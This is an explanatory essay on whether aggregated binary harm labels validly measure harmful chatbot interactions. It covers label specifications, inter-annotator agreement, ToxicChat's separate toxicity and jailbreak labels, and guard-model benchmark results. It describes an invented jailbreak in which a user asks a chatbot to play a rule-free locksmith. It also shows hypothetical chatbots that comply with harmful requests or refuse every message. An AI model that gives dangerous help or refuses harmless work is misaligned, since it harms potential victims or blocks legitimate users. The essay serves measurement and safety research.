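# Whether aggregated binary labels can validly measure harmful AI interactions

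## What a harm label is and what makes it valid

A harm label records whether a piece of text is harmful. In AI safety work, the text is usually all or part of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and the label is usually binary, such as toxic or not toxic, or safe or unsafe. The annotators who assign the labels may be crowdworkers, specialists, or language models used in place of people. Developers use the labels to train guard models (classifiers that screen messages to or from an AI system) and to measure how often a system misbehaves. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard test sets with a scoring rule) and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the share of items that fall into one of two categories.

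Harmfulness is what social scientists call a construct, something people want to measure but cannot observe directly, like intelligence or democracy. People infer it from what they can see, such as a slur in a message or the steps of a burglary in a reply. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct its users say it captures. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things like personality, where no one can look up the right answer. No one can look up the right answer for a harm label either, and the validity of harm labels depends a good deal on how people produce them.

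### One conversation, from specification to score

In an invented case, a user calls a chatbot a useless heap of junk, tells it to play a locksmith who has no rules, and asks how to get into a neighbour's flat while the neighbour is away. The chatbot declines the role and refuses to help anyone enter a home without permission. It then adds that nobody should rely on a spring latch alone, because a burglar can slip one with a plastic card.

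The team collecting the data has written a one-sentence label specification, the definition and rules that annotators must apply: "Mark the conversation unsafe if it contains harmful content." Five annotators read the conversation separately. Ana marks it unsafe because of the insult, Ben because the user is planning a burglary, and Chloe because of the plastic card. Dev marks it safe because the chatbot refused. So does Ela, who thinks the tip is ordinary home-security advice.

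The conversation is labeled unsafe by a vote of three to two. In the dataset, 180 of the 1,000 conversations have this label, and the team reports that 18% of the chatbot's conversations are unsafe. Another team trains a guard model on the dataset.

Information is lost at three points. The first is the specification, which gives one label to items that are harmful in different ways. The user's message contains offensive content (text that insults, demeans, threatens or is obscene, whatever its author wants from the model), a request for help with a crime, and a jailbreak attempt, which is a message designed to make a model break its own rules. These can easily occur separately, as in a polite request for burglary instructions or the many rude messages that contain no dangerous request.

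The team also chose the whole conversation as its unit of labelling, rather than the user's message or the model's reply alone. The user's insult and the chatbot's refusal therefore share one label, and someone reading "unsafe" in the file cannot tell who did what. Labelling only the reply would not entirely solve the problem. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) point out that annotators may judge the same output differently depending on whether they see the user's input.

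Finally, the vote merges several annotators' judgments into one. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label, and in this example the three annotators in the majority had three different reasons. Perspectivism is an approach that objects to this step and keeps annotators' differing judgments as data.

Real tools are often less crude than the invented specification. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists SORRY-Bench, whose evaluator gives only a yes or no, alongside Meta's LlamaGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian, which add a risk category to the binary judgment. But results can be merged further after labeling. Yu and colleagues single out HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests and reports one attack success rate across very different kinds of request. That rate is the share of adversarial requests for which a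 judge (the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful) finds that the system misbehaved. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into a single number, which readers commonly take as a measurement of model safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026).

### Four levels of measurement

Political scientists had a similar problem measuring democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) separated four levels that researchers tend to conflate. The background concept is all the meanings that people attach to a word. The precisely defined concept, which they call the "systematized concept", is the one meaning a researcher has chosen and spelled out. The instrument, which they call an indicator, is any procedure for scoring cases, and the score is the result for a particular case.

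| Level | In a study of democracy | In a harm dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "democratic" | Everything people mean by "harmful" |
| Precisely defined concept | Free elections, with an elected government that has real power to rule | Replies that give usable help with a crime |
| Instrument | The rules for scoring each country | The specification, the annotators, what they see, the voting rule |
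| Score | Mexico before 2000: say, 5 out of 10 | This reply: safe |

On this account, a measurement is valid when people can meaningfully interpret its scores in terms of the precisely defined concept. Adcock and Collier deliberately leave the background concept out of this test. Suppose someone objects to Mexico's democracy score of 5. If they think the scorers applied the definition badly, they are questioning the score's validity. If they think the definition omits something essential to democracy, they are disputing the concept, which checking the scores can't settle.

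The invented specification has nothing at the second level, because its instructions use the background concept, "harmful content", without defining it. Each of the five annotators therefore supplied a private definition, and there is no good way to say which of them made a mistake. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in their position paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, that machine learning researchers often go straight from a loose idea to an instrument in this way. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping. The crowdworkers behind both had only high-level definitions, and had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

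Wallach and colleagues also show how to fill in the missing level for text that demeans social groups. A team first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then searches the research literature for observable patterns that make text demeaning, for example equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Annotators count how often each pattern occurs in an output, and the sum is that output's score. The advantage of this scheme is that people can challenge every step. A disabled reader can object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", without reading any code. Aggregation rules are also part of the instrument in this scheme, alongside guidelines and classifiers, so a majority vote needs a justification just as the wording of the guidelines does.

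Researchers can improve a definition after seeing the scores it produces. Those who defined democracy by its procedures found that they gave high scores to some Central and South American countries where the military still controlled whole areas of policy. Many of them amended the definition to require that the elected government have real power to govern. Adcock and Collier call this a friendly amendment. The definition of harm could be amended in the same way after the latch case, by adding a rule on how to treat information that anyone can find on a locksmith's website.

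Interpreting the 18% takes more than a good definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a team must specify the population it wants to describe and the quantity it wants to estimate. If the 1,000 conversations came from red teaming, where testers deliberately try to provoke failures, the figure will greatly overstate how often harm occurs in ordinary use, even if every label is correct.

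### Kinds of evidence for validity

Nobody can compare a harm label directly with harmfulness itself, so the evidence for its validity has to come from several sources. Methodologists have traditionally sorted this evidence into kinds of validity, and Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives attached to the word "validity". Five of these kinds cover most of what matters for harm labels.

| Kind | Question | Example |
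|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the labels look plausible? | A dataset that marks a soup recipe unsafe fails at a glance. |
| Content validity | Does the instrument cover all of the defined concept and nothing else? | A specification for "help with violence" that covers guns and omits poisons has a hole in it. |
| Convergent validity | Do the labels agree with other measurements of the same construct? | Two teams labelling burglary help should flag mostly the same replies. |
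| Discriminant validity | Do the labels stay apart from measurements of different constructs? | Labels for burglary help should not rise and fall with the number of swear words. |
| Criterion validity | Do the labels match a more direct measurement? | Instructions labelled "usable" should work when a locksmith tries them on a door. |

Face validity is the weakest of these. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) treat it as a quick plausibility check that a measurement has to pass before other checks are worth doing. Adcock and Collier avoid the term because it has so many definitions.

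A measure can lack content validity because it omits part of the concept or because it includes something outside it. Measures of democracy have shown both faults. Several prominent scholars defined democracy as requiring universal suffrage but used indicators that covered only men's right to vote. When the political scientist Pamela Paxton included women's suffrage, the scores changed substantially. Tatu Vanhanen tried to measure political competition by the share of votes going to parties other than the largest, and critics replied that he was partly measuring the structure of the party system. The invented harm label has this second fault if anyone uses it to judge the chatbot, because it also counts the user's insult.

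Agreement between two measurements is weaker evidence of validity when both share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a score used in US courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It treats arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so it would probably agree well with other scores that do the same. Two classifiers trained on labels that mix insults with dangerous requests would also agree because of their shared flaw. Discriminant evidence requires judgment too. Demeaning text is often hostile, so labels for the two should correlate somewhat, and Wallach and colleagues would worry about either a near-perfect correlation or none at all. Researchers have begun to run convergent and discriminant tests on real safety benchmarks, and the results vary by type of harm.

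Criterion validity would be the most desirable evidence for harm labels, but it is mostly unavailable. Survey researchers can compare what people say about voting with official voting records. Harm labels can be checked this way only on narrow questions, such as whether a trick for opening a door works, because there is no such record for "harmful" in general. Machine learning papers often report accuracy against "ground truth", but that is normally another set of annotators' labels. Agreement with those labels is convergent evidence rather than criterion evidence, and it is only as good as the labels themselves. Wallach and colleagues warn that wide use of a set of labels does not show that anyone has validated it.

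Psychologists once treated these kinds of validity as separate, any one of which would do, but later came to see them as different sorts of evidence about a single question. Jacobs and Wallach add that validity is always a matter of degree. So we can't usefully say whether a harm label is valid until we know what claim it is supposed to support.

### Reliability, agreement and kappa

Jacobs and Wallach use two borrowed questions to distinguish reliability ("can it be repeated?") from validity ("is it right?"). They use height as an example. If someone measures a person's height many times with a ruler, each measurement will be a little off in no particular direction, so the average approaches the true height. But on dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, men more often and by more, and averaging a million profiles will not remove the exaggeration.

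Majority voting, like averaging, reduces the effect of independent errors. If the specification is precise and each of five annotators independently misapplies it to one conversation in five, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the specification leads every annotator to treat swearing as danger, they will all make the same error, and adding more annotators will not correct it.

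Some methodologists consider a noisy measurement valid if its scores are right on average, while others say it must first be reliable. Adcock and Collier don't take a side. The stricter view looks safer for binary labels, because random mistakes do not cancel out in a rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations are truly unsafe under a clear definition, and annotators mislabel a random 10% of the conversations. They will catch 45 of the unsafe ones and wrongly flag 95 of the safe ones, so the reported rate is 14% when the true rate is 5%.

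The simplest check on reliability is percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters datasets in which one answer dominates, since two people who mark nearly everything safe will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced a correction for this, now known as Cohen's kappa:

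κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 conversations. They agree that 10 are unsafe and 80 are safe. Ana alone marks another 5 unsafe, and Ben alone marks a different 5, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each marked 15 conversations unsafe. If they had assigned labels at random at that rate, they would have agreed on "unsafe" with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and on "safe" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, for an expected agreement of 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

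Kappa depends heavily on the base rate of unsafe conversations. If Ana and Ben had agreed on 45 unsafe and 45 safe conversations and disagreed on the same 10, percent agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Comparing kappas from two datasets with different shares of unsafe items is therefore risky.

Even a high kappa is evidence only of reliability. In the burglary conversation, Ana and Ben count as agreeing, though she was judging manners and he was judging intent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) makes a parallel point about tests of ability, that a reliable benchmark is useful only as a way to reliably estimate what it stands for.

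### A binary label need not be a merged one

Most of this disagreement arose because the annotators were answering different questions, not because the format was yes-or-no. The same five annotators would hardly disagree about the conversation if they were asked three narrower yes-or-no questions. All five would say that the user insults the chatbot, and all five would say that the user asks for help with a crime. Perhaps only Chloe would say that the reply gives usable help with getting into the flat. The votes would then be 5–0, 5–0 and 1–4, compared with 3–2 on the single merged question.

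Some experimental evidence supports keeping the two ideas apart. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested every combination of prompts and scoring procedures from five safety benchmarks on 13 open-source models. They generated each reply once and reused it, so differences between scorers could not come from the replies. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked about 97% of replies unsafe, because it counts almost any answer as unsafe. The other four scorers marked roughly 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same replies unsafe.

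The 12% came from JailbreakBench's binary scorer, which labels a reply unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details. Apart from the near-ceiling ForbiddenQuestions scorer, it also had the unsafe rate that varied least across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056. HarmEval's scorer is also binary, but its criterion is much looser (whether the response raises an ethical concern), and its unsafe rate varied more, with an average standard deviation of 0.139.

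That comparison is only suggestive, because the two scorers also use different judge models, and a scorer that seldom gives the label "unsafe" has less room to vary. Consistent scores also aren't necessarily correct. The ForbiddenQuestions scores stayed near their ceiling whichever prompts were used, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell had to leave that scorer out when comparing models because the models' scores barely differed.

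Binary labels have a drawback even for a single narrow question, because they don't record degree. Adcock and Collier report a good test of whether this matters. Zachary Elkins used both a yes-or-no measure and a graded measure of democracy to test the hypothesis that democracies do not fight one another. The two kinds of measure correlate strongly, but the graded one strongly supported the hypothesis, while the yes-or-no one gave no statistically significant support. This result counts against the binary measure only for someone who already accepts the hypothesis. Adcock and Collier want researchers to justify their choice of measure by what they will use it for, and don't conclude that democracy is inherently a matter of degree. A guard model has to block a message or let it through, which is a decent reason for a binary output but a weaker reason for collecting only binary labels.

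### How often benchmarks define what they measure

The largest check of current practice is *Measuring what Matters*, a review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences, then used keywords, an automated screen and a manual check to select 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts coded the steps between what each benchmark was meant to measure and the claims its paper made.

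Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. They give "harmlessness" as an example. Only about four papers in ten therefore gave a widely agreed definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

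The papers defined the target as a composite of several parts for 61.2% of benchmarks, the figure closest to the problem of merging. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately, but say that combining several measures of the same concept can help when none is adequate alone. Five ways of asking whether a reply gives usable help with a burglary would qualify for that exception, but labels for insults, burglary requests and jailbreak attempts would qualify only if somebody first showed that they measure the same concept.

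Most of the 445 benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning or coding, and only 8.1% concern alignment, so the percentages may not apply to harm labels. The review by Yu and colleagues is more relevant because it covers 210 safety benchmarks, but its findings are no more reassuring. 38% of these benchmarks tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or societal standard, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity.

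Bean and colleagues also checked the reliability of their own coding, which many benchmark papers do not do. Two reviewers coded each paper in a random sample of 46, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa that calculates chance agreement from the number of possible answers. The reviewers were experts using a detailed codebook, but they still disagreed fairly often about what a paper had done.

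## Offensive content and jailbreak attempts under one label

In the burglary example, the user insulted the chatbot and, in the same message, tried to persuade it to break its rules. Datasets of chatbot conversations often label both behaviours "toxic", although the two differ in ways that matter for measurement. ToxicChat, a widely used dataset, contains enough detail to work out how combining them affects a score.

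### What each one harms, and how annotators can tell

Offensive content hurts the people it targets or the people who have to read it, so a user who swears at a chatbot in private may not hurt anybody. A jailbreak attempt doesn't hurt anyone by itself, but it can lead to harm if the model reveals something it should have withheld. The victim is then usually someone outside the conversation, such as a neighbour whose flat is burgled.

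Annotators can usually recognise offensive content from its wording, though context matters, since friends insult each other for fun. A jailbreak attempt may be polite, so annotators have to work out the message's purpose. They also need to know the model's rules, since trying to make a chatbot swear is a jailbreak attempt only if its developer forbids swearing.

Alarming words are poor evidence of what a person intends. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard model that screens chatbots' replies, and reports that the model could flag "coke" when it meant the drink, or "kill the lights". A detector that relies on vocabulary will make mistakes like these and will also miss a polite attacker.

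Offensive messages and jailbreak attempts also call for different responses. A chatbot can reasonably ignore an insult and answer the question, or ask the user to calm down. It should keep to its rules when a user attempts a jailbreak, and its developer will want to see the message to fix whatever weakness it exploits. If a help desk treats every angry customer as an attacker, it will annoy many people without becoming more secure.

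### How ToxicChat came to have two labels

For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled messages that people sent to the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation and dropped messages that were very short or not in English. The final dataset has 10,166 messages. Four of the researchers annotated the messages themselves because they didn't want to show crowdworkers text that might contain personal information.

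The annotators gave each message a binary toxicity label, using definitions that other researchers had written for offensive language on social media. Lin and colleagues also describe toxicity more broadly, as covering offensiveness, sexism, hateful speech and "some other undesired content". A message counted as toxic if at least three of the four annotators agreed. In the main round, two annotators saw each message, and the team discussed conflicts until it agreed.

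The jailbreak label was an afterthought. During a trial on 720 messages, the annotators noticed users trying to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content with text that looked partly harmless. They treated such messages as a special case of toxic input and added a second label for them. In the finished dataset, 7.10% of messages are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreak attempts, or about 722 and 178 messages. (A blog post by Lin and colleagues gives slightly higher rates, 7.18% and 1.78%.)

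One could reasonably call a jailbreak attempt toxic because the user wants toxic output. The same argument covers another of the paper's examples, in which a user asks for a ranking of races by IQ and adds a cheerful "Thanks!". That message contains no offensive word or trick, but the answer would be offensive. So the toxic label covers abusive messages, polite requests for demeaning material, and attempts to break the model's rules. A moderator might well want to know about all of them, but definitions written for social media fit them badly, because people on social media mostly post offensive content themselves rather than ask the website to write it.

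Lin and colleagues also reduced their labelling work with a filter that may have affected jailbreak attempts more than other messages. They scored the messages with Perspective API, a commercial tool that rates the toxicity of text, and labelled those below a very low score (about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1) as non-toxic without reading them. This removed 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages. On the trial data, the filter missed only 1 of 48 toxic messages. But if 1.75% of the trial messages were jailbreak attempts, there were only about 13 of them, too few to tell how many polite ones the filter loses. The true rate could be somewhat higher than 1.75%.

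### How much 96% agreement is worth

The annotators agreed 96.11% of the time on the trial messages, but high agreement was easier to reach because only 7.22% of those messages were toxic.

Suppose the 96.11% is simple agreement between pairs of annotators, each of whom marks 7.22% of messages toxic. By chance, they would agree on 0.0722² + 0.9278², or about 86.6%, of the messages. Cohen's kappa would then be (0.961 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866), or about 0.71, which is decent but leaves a good deal of disagreement about which messages are toxic.

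Under the same assumption, each annotator marks 52 of the 720 messages toxic, and the two disagree on 28. Both therefore mark the same 38 messages toxic, and each marks another 14 that the other doesn't. They agree on 58% of the 66 messages that at least one of them marks toxic.

The agreement figure is even less informative about jailbreak attempts, because the annotators could have disagreed about all 13 or so in the trial and still reached 98% by agreeing about everything else. A team that wants to know whether people consistently recognise jailbreak attempts has to measure agreement on that question separately, preferably on a sample with many more of them.

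### Two detectors with opposite strengths

Lin and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, on several older datasets and tested the copies on ToxicChat. One of the older datasets, RealToxicityPrompts, consists of sentences from the web scored for things like profanity, insults and threats. Another, ToxiGen, consists of statements that the language model GPT-3 generated about social groups, many of them hateful without using any slurs.

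The researchers measured precision (the share of flagged messages that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic messages that the detector flags). They also reported recall on jailbreak attempts alone. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Training data | Precision | Recall, all toxic messages | Recall, jailbreak attempts | Recall, other toxic messages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
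| RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9% | 67.5% | 37.7% | about 77% |
| ToxiGen | 20.4% | 61.3% | 80.0% | about 55% |
| Six older datasets pooled | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% | about 48% |
| ToxicChat itself | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% | about 64% |

On overall recall, the detector trained on RealToxicityPrompts looks slightly better than the one trained on ToxiGen. But it finds fewer than half as many jailbreak attempts. It makes up for this on the other toxic messages, which are about three times as common. Since jailbreak attempts make up roughly a quarter of the toxic messages (1.75 / 7.10), overall recall is:

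overall recall = 0.25 × recall on jailbreak attempts + 0.75 × recall on the rest

For RealToxicityPrompts, recall on the rest is (67.5 − 0.25 × 37.7) / 0.75, or about 77%. For ToxiGen, it is (61.3 − 0.25 × 80.0) / 0.75, or about 55%. Overall recall is 6 points higher for RealToxicityPrompts than for ToxiGen, but it is 42 points lower on one kind of message and 22 points higher on the other.

This calculation assumes that every jailbreak attempt also has the toxic label, which fits the description of jailbreak attempts as a special case of toxic input. The result doesn't depend much on the exact share of jailbreak attempts. If they were only a fifth of the toxic messages, recall on the rest would be about 75% and 57%.

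The jailbreak result is also much more reliable than the overall ranking. Over five training runs, the ToxiGen detector's overall recall had a standard deviation of 6.7 points, more than the amount by which it trailed the RealToxicityPrompts detector. The test half of the dataset should contain about 90 jailbreak attempts, so each jailbreak recall has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, much smaller than the 42-point gap in jailbreak recall.

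The two detectors seem to have learned to detect different things. For every 100 toxic messages in the test data, the ToxiGen detector wrongly flags about 240 harmless ones, compared with about 115 for the other detector. If it were only more likely to flag any message, it should also find more of both kinds of toxic message, but it finds fewer of the ordinary kind.

Overall recall therefore depends on who uses the chatbot, even when the detectors stay the same. In ToxicChat's mixture, the RealToxicityPrompts detector has the higher recall. The ToxiGen detector would overtake it if jailbreak attempts exceeded roughly 35% of toxic messages. If they made up half, recall would be about 68% for the ToxiGen detector and about 58% for the RealToxicityPrompts detector.

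Adding more toxicity data didn't solve the problem. A detector trained only on ToxiGen found 80.0% of jailbreak attempts, but one trained on ToxiGen and the five other older datasets found only 5.1%. Lin and colleagues conclude that a good toxicity detector may not be a good jailbreak detector. They could reach this conclusion only because they had labeled jailbreak attempts separately.

Even a developer who wants to block every toxic message needs to know whether the ones getting through are insults or jailbreak attempts, and a single recall figure doesn't show that.

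### When researchers use one to measure the other

These 2023 detectors are outdated, but the labels are still in use, and later work hasn't always distinguished between toxicity and jailbreaking. *GradSafe* (2024) tests a method for detecting jailbreak prompts on ToxicChat, which it describes as prompts annotated with toxicity. About three quarters of the toxic messages in that dataset are not jailbreak attempts, so a detector that flagged every jailbreak attempt and nothing else would have a recall of about 25% against the toxicity label.

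Promptfoo's *ToxicChat Plugin*, part of a tool for testing chatbots, combines the labels differently. It selects messages marked as toxic or as jailbreak attempts, and uses them to test how well a model handles toxic prompts and resists jailbreaking. By default it runs five tests. If it draws these at random from a pool in which a quarter of messages are jailbreak attempts, the chance of drawing none is 0.75⁵, so about 24% of runs would not test jailbreak resistance, and the user might not notice.

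Some researchers go further and infer jailbreaks from toxicity. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) sorts 2.2 million conversations by automatic toxicity scores. If both the user and the chatbot score above 0.5, the conversation counts as a successful jailbreak. If only the user does, it counts as an unsuccessful one, and all other conversations count as normal. Automatic scoring makes it practical to label this many conversations, but this method misclassifies some simple cases. It would count a conversation in which the user and chatbot swear at each other as a successful jailbreak, and it would label a polite attack as normal even if the chatbot calmly explained how to commit a burglary.

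*WildChat* (2024), an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, uses seven well-known jailbreak prompts to identify attacks, but it counts an attack as successful if either of two toxicity classifiers flags the reply. On this measure, the most effective prompt succeeded 71.16% of the time. That success rate may be a good estimate of how often the prompt produced offensive or sexual text. (According to one of the classifiers, 88.51% of toxic user messages in the dataset were sexual.) The success rate is a much weaker estimate of how often the prompt produced dangerous help, because dangerous help need not sound toxic.

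*Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (2024) defines toxic prompts as those that cause a model to generate harmful, unethical or inappropriate responses. Taken literally, this makes toxicity depend on how a model responds to a message, regardless of the message's wording. The same message would be toxic when sent to a model that complies and harmless when sent to one that refuses, so a dataset labelled this way could be out of date when the next model is released.

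### More recent guard models on ToxicChat

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent test in *CourtGuard*. In their system, also called CourtGuard, two language models debate whether a chatbot's reply breaks a written safety policy, and a third gives a verdict. The researchers compared the system with existing guard models on eight sets of conversations, including 270 items from ToxicChat.

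They report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The averages for the other seven sets below are calculated from their results. The last column gives scores after they reviewed and changed some of the labels.

| Guard | Average F1, other seven sets | F1, ToxicChat | F1, ToxicChat with changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
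| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| WildGuard | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| X-Guard (sees only the user's message) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| CourtGuard, best version | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Most of the guards do far worse on ToxicChat than elsewhere. With 270 items these scores are imprecise, but a drop from 0.84 to 0.32 is much too large to be due to chance. A scarcity of unsafe items doesn't seem to explain the drop either, though it tends to lower F1. WildGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard both score at least 0.90 on the XSTest sample (harmless prompts that sound dangerous, along with some that really are), where the results imply that only about one item in six is unsafe.

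The label is the more likely cause. ToxicChat has two labels, while CourtGuard needs a single verdict of safe or unsafe. The sample contains 180 items marked toxic and 90 marked as jailbreak attempts, with some overlap. The published accuracy, recall and F1 imply that only about 90 of the 270 items counted as unsafe. That matches the number of jailbreak attempts, so perhaps the toxicity label didn't count towards the verdict at all. If so, a guard would have lost points for flagging ordinary abuse. Other rules could also give a total of 90, but counting items as unsafe based on the toxicity label alone would give 180.

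With 90 unsafe items, a guard model that always answered "safe" would be right 67% of the time. WildGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard were each right 66% of the time. Both are capable models, so it seems much more likely that they used a different criterion from the labels than that they are no better than this baseline at telling safe conversations from unsafe ones.

### What the CourtGuard audit found

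Suleymanov and colleagues came to a similar conclusion after reviewing items where CourtGuard's verdict differed from the dataset's label. They changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with CourtGuard. On ToxicChat, they changed 39 of 270 labels (14.44%).

They give three main causes but don't count how many changes each accounts for. Some items had an empty or missing reply, which can't help anyone do anything harmful. Some contained sexual or harassing material, which policies treat differently. And turning two labels into one verdict caused systematic disagreements, especially where the chatbot had refused a jailbreak attempt.

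ToxicChat's jailbreak label records whether the user attempted a jailbreak, while CourtGuard classifies the chatbot's reply and automatically marks it safe if it contains an explicit refusal phrase. When a chatbot refuses a jailbreak attempt, "jailbreak attempt" and "safe" are both correct. But if the jailbreak label is converted to "unsafe", CourtGuard's answer is counted as an error.

The scores give this explanation some independent support. Comparing them before and after the audit suggests that the number of unsafe items fell from about 90 to between 70 and 80, so more labels changed from unsafe to safe than the reverse. We would expect this if refusals and empty replies were a large part of the problem. X-Guard's scores are also informative because it is not given the reply. It does about as well on ToxicChat as on the other sets, and it is the only guard in the table whose score fell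 after the audit, though only by 0.02.

Another comparison points the same way. Lenin and colleagues report that the guard model ShieldGemma-27B scored an F1 of 0.73 on ToxicChat when classifying users' messages. When Suleymanov and colleagues used it to classify whether the chatbot's replies broke the rules, it scored 0.31. That is a very large gap for one model on one dataset, though not all of it comes from the change of question, because the samples and set-ups also differ.

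However, the audit can't measure how well CourtGuard performs, because the auditors reviewed only the labels it disagreed with. Its score could therefore only go up, and any mistakes it shared with the dataset remained. CourtGuard's F1 on ToxicChat rose by 0.20, but GPT-OSS-Safeguard's rose by 0.18 on the same changed labels, so the changes didn't just reflect CourtGuard's peculiarities.

Suleymanov and colleagues are a bit inconsistent about what they were fixing. They sometimes call the problem "label noise", but they also write that a changed label doesn't necessarily mean the original was wrong. For ToxicChat, the second description seems better. More careful annotators would reduce noise, but they would still correctly mark a refused jailbreak attempt as a jailbreak attempt.

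Lenin and colleagues separate these possibilities in their review of 3,107 errors that a version of their guard made on other safety benchmarks. They attribute 66.6% of the errors to the guard, 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements about policy, with some errors having two causes. Nobody has published the same breakdown for ToxicChat's 39 changed labels, which would help show whether to correct individual labels or replace the conversion rule.

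## Labelling the user's request, the model's reply or the whole conversation

Whether a refused jailbreak attempt counts as a "harmful interaction" depends on whether the phrase means that the user wanted something harmful, that the model supplied something harmful, or that the exchange as a whole made harm more likely. A label specification has to use one of these as its unit of labelling or include a separate question for each.

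### What one label hides when the model refuses

Suppose a team sends the same 100 messages to three chatbots. Twenty of the messages ask for something harmful, and the other 80 are harmless, such as requests for recipes. The first chatbot refuses the 20 harmful requests and answers the rest, the second answers all 100 messages, and the third refuses all 100. All the replies to the harmless messages are harmless too. Annotators mark a conversation unsafe if anything in it is harmful, including the request.

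| Conversations in which... | Refuses the 20 harmful requests | Complies with everything | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything is harmful (the single label) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| the request is harmful | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| the reply is harmful | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| the model refuses | 20 | 0 | 100 |

All three chatbots score 20% unsafe, because the score depends only on the messages the team chose to send. The score can even make a safer chatbot look worse than a more dangerous one. If the first chatbot insulted five of the 80 ordinary users, its total would rise to 25, higher than that of the chatbot that gave dangerous help 20 times.

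Labelling the reply identifies the second chatbot but doesn't distinguish the first from the third. To do that, annotators also have to record refusals. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The model might give the command or decline to discuss violence, and both replies are harmless.

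They also tested whether harm labels could stand in for refusal labels. They took guard models that don't detect refusals and counted every "safe" reply as a refusal and every "unsafe" one as compliance. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.91 for finding harmful replies but only 0.64 for finding refusals. On harmful requests alone, its F1 for refusals was 0.85, since a safe reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal.

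WildGuard labels separately whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the model refused. Three people labelled each item in its test set. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two annotators), was 0.55 for harmful requests, 0.50 for harmful replies and 0.72 for refusals. People agreed fairly well on whether the model refused, but harm was still hard to judge even when the request and the reply were labelled separately.

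### Separating intent from content

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) splits the label for each category of harm into two yes-or-no questions. The intent question is whether there is an attempt to cause harm or obtain something harmful, and the content question is whether harmful material appears in the conversation. Annotators answer both about the full conversation, because an attacker can work towards something harmful through messages that each look innocent.

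The two answers give four combinations. For harassment, they might look like this:

| | Harmful content | No harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful intent** | A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker, and the chatbot writes it. | The user makes the same request, and the chatbot refuses. |
| **No harmful intent** | A user asks for a summary of a forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse of a real person. | A user asks how to report harassment at work, and the chatbot explains. |

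A filter on a consumer chatbot mainly needs the left-hand column, because it is meant to keep harmful material away from users and the operator may not care whether they asked for it. A company's security team needs the top row, including the refusals, because an employee who makes the same request every day may be worth investigating even if the chatbot never complies.

Calculating an attack success rate requires both cells in the top row, because the rate is the number of conversations with both intent and content divided by the number with intent. In the 100-message test, the rate would be 0 out of 20 for the first chatbot and 20 out of 20 for the second. The bottom-right cell is also useful, because a filter that blocks conversations there obstructs legitimate users.

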